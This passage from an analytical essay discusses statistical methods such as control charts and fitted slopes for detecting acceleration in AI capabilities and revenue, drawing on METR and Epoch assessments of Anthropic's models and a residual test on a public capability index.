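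METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If so, a joint chart with a compute series should detect the acceleration more easily than a rise in all three series, because the models improved faster than the growth in compute would predict. Outsiders can't run that chart on Anthropic's figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

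Total revenue can accelerate even when each company's growth rate stays constant. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, so a chart of total revenue could signal even if both companies stayed on trend.

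Epoch, Jaffe and Sherburn look for acceleration by comparing fitted slopes, not with T², MCUSUM or MEWMA. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic does the same with its internal index, using a two-piece linear fit to scores for about 300 models. Companies use thresholds during development, but it can be unclear whether a model has crossed one. For example, Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A numerical control limit, fixed in advance for a published series, would leave less room for such disagreement.

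The public index now has much better data than in 2024. The 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 leave 11 degrees of freedom around the line fitted to them. With the uncertainty from extrapolating that line included, Claude Fable 5.2's residual of 6.1 points has a t value of 4.3 and a p-value of about 0.001, so a chart of the index alone raises an alarm at the 0.5% level. The alarm is provisional because the test ignores errors in the scores and the change of index edition.

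With 13 records, adding series also raises the T² limit far less than it does with five. The 0.5% limit rises from 12.2 for one series to 20.7 for two and 32.0 for three, while for the five-record baseline it rises from 55.6 to 597 and then to about 194,500. To use the 13-record limits, the observer needs a time horizon and a compute figure for each of the 13 dates, but METR has not measured all the record-setting models.
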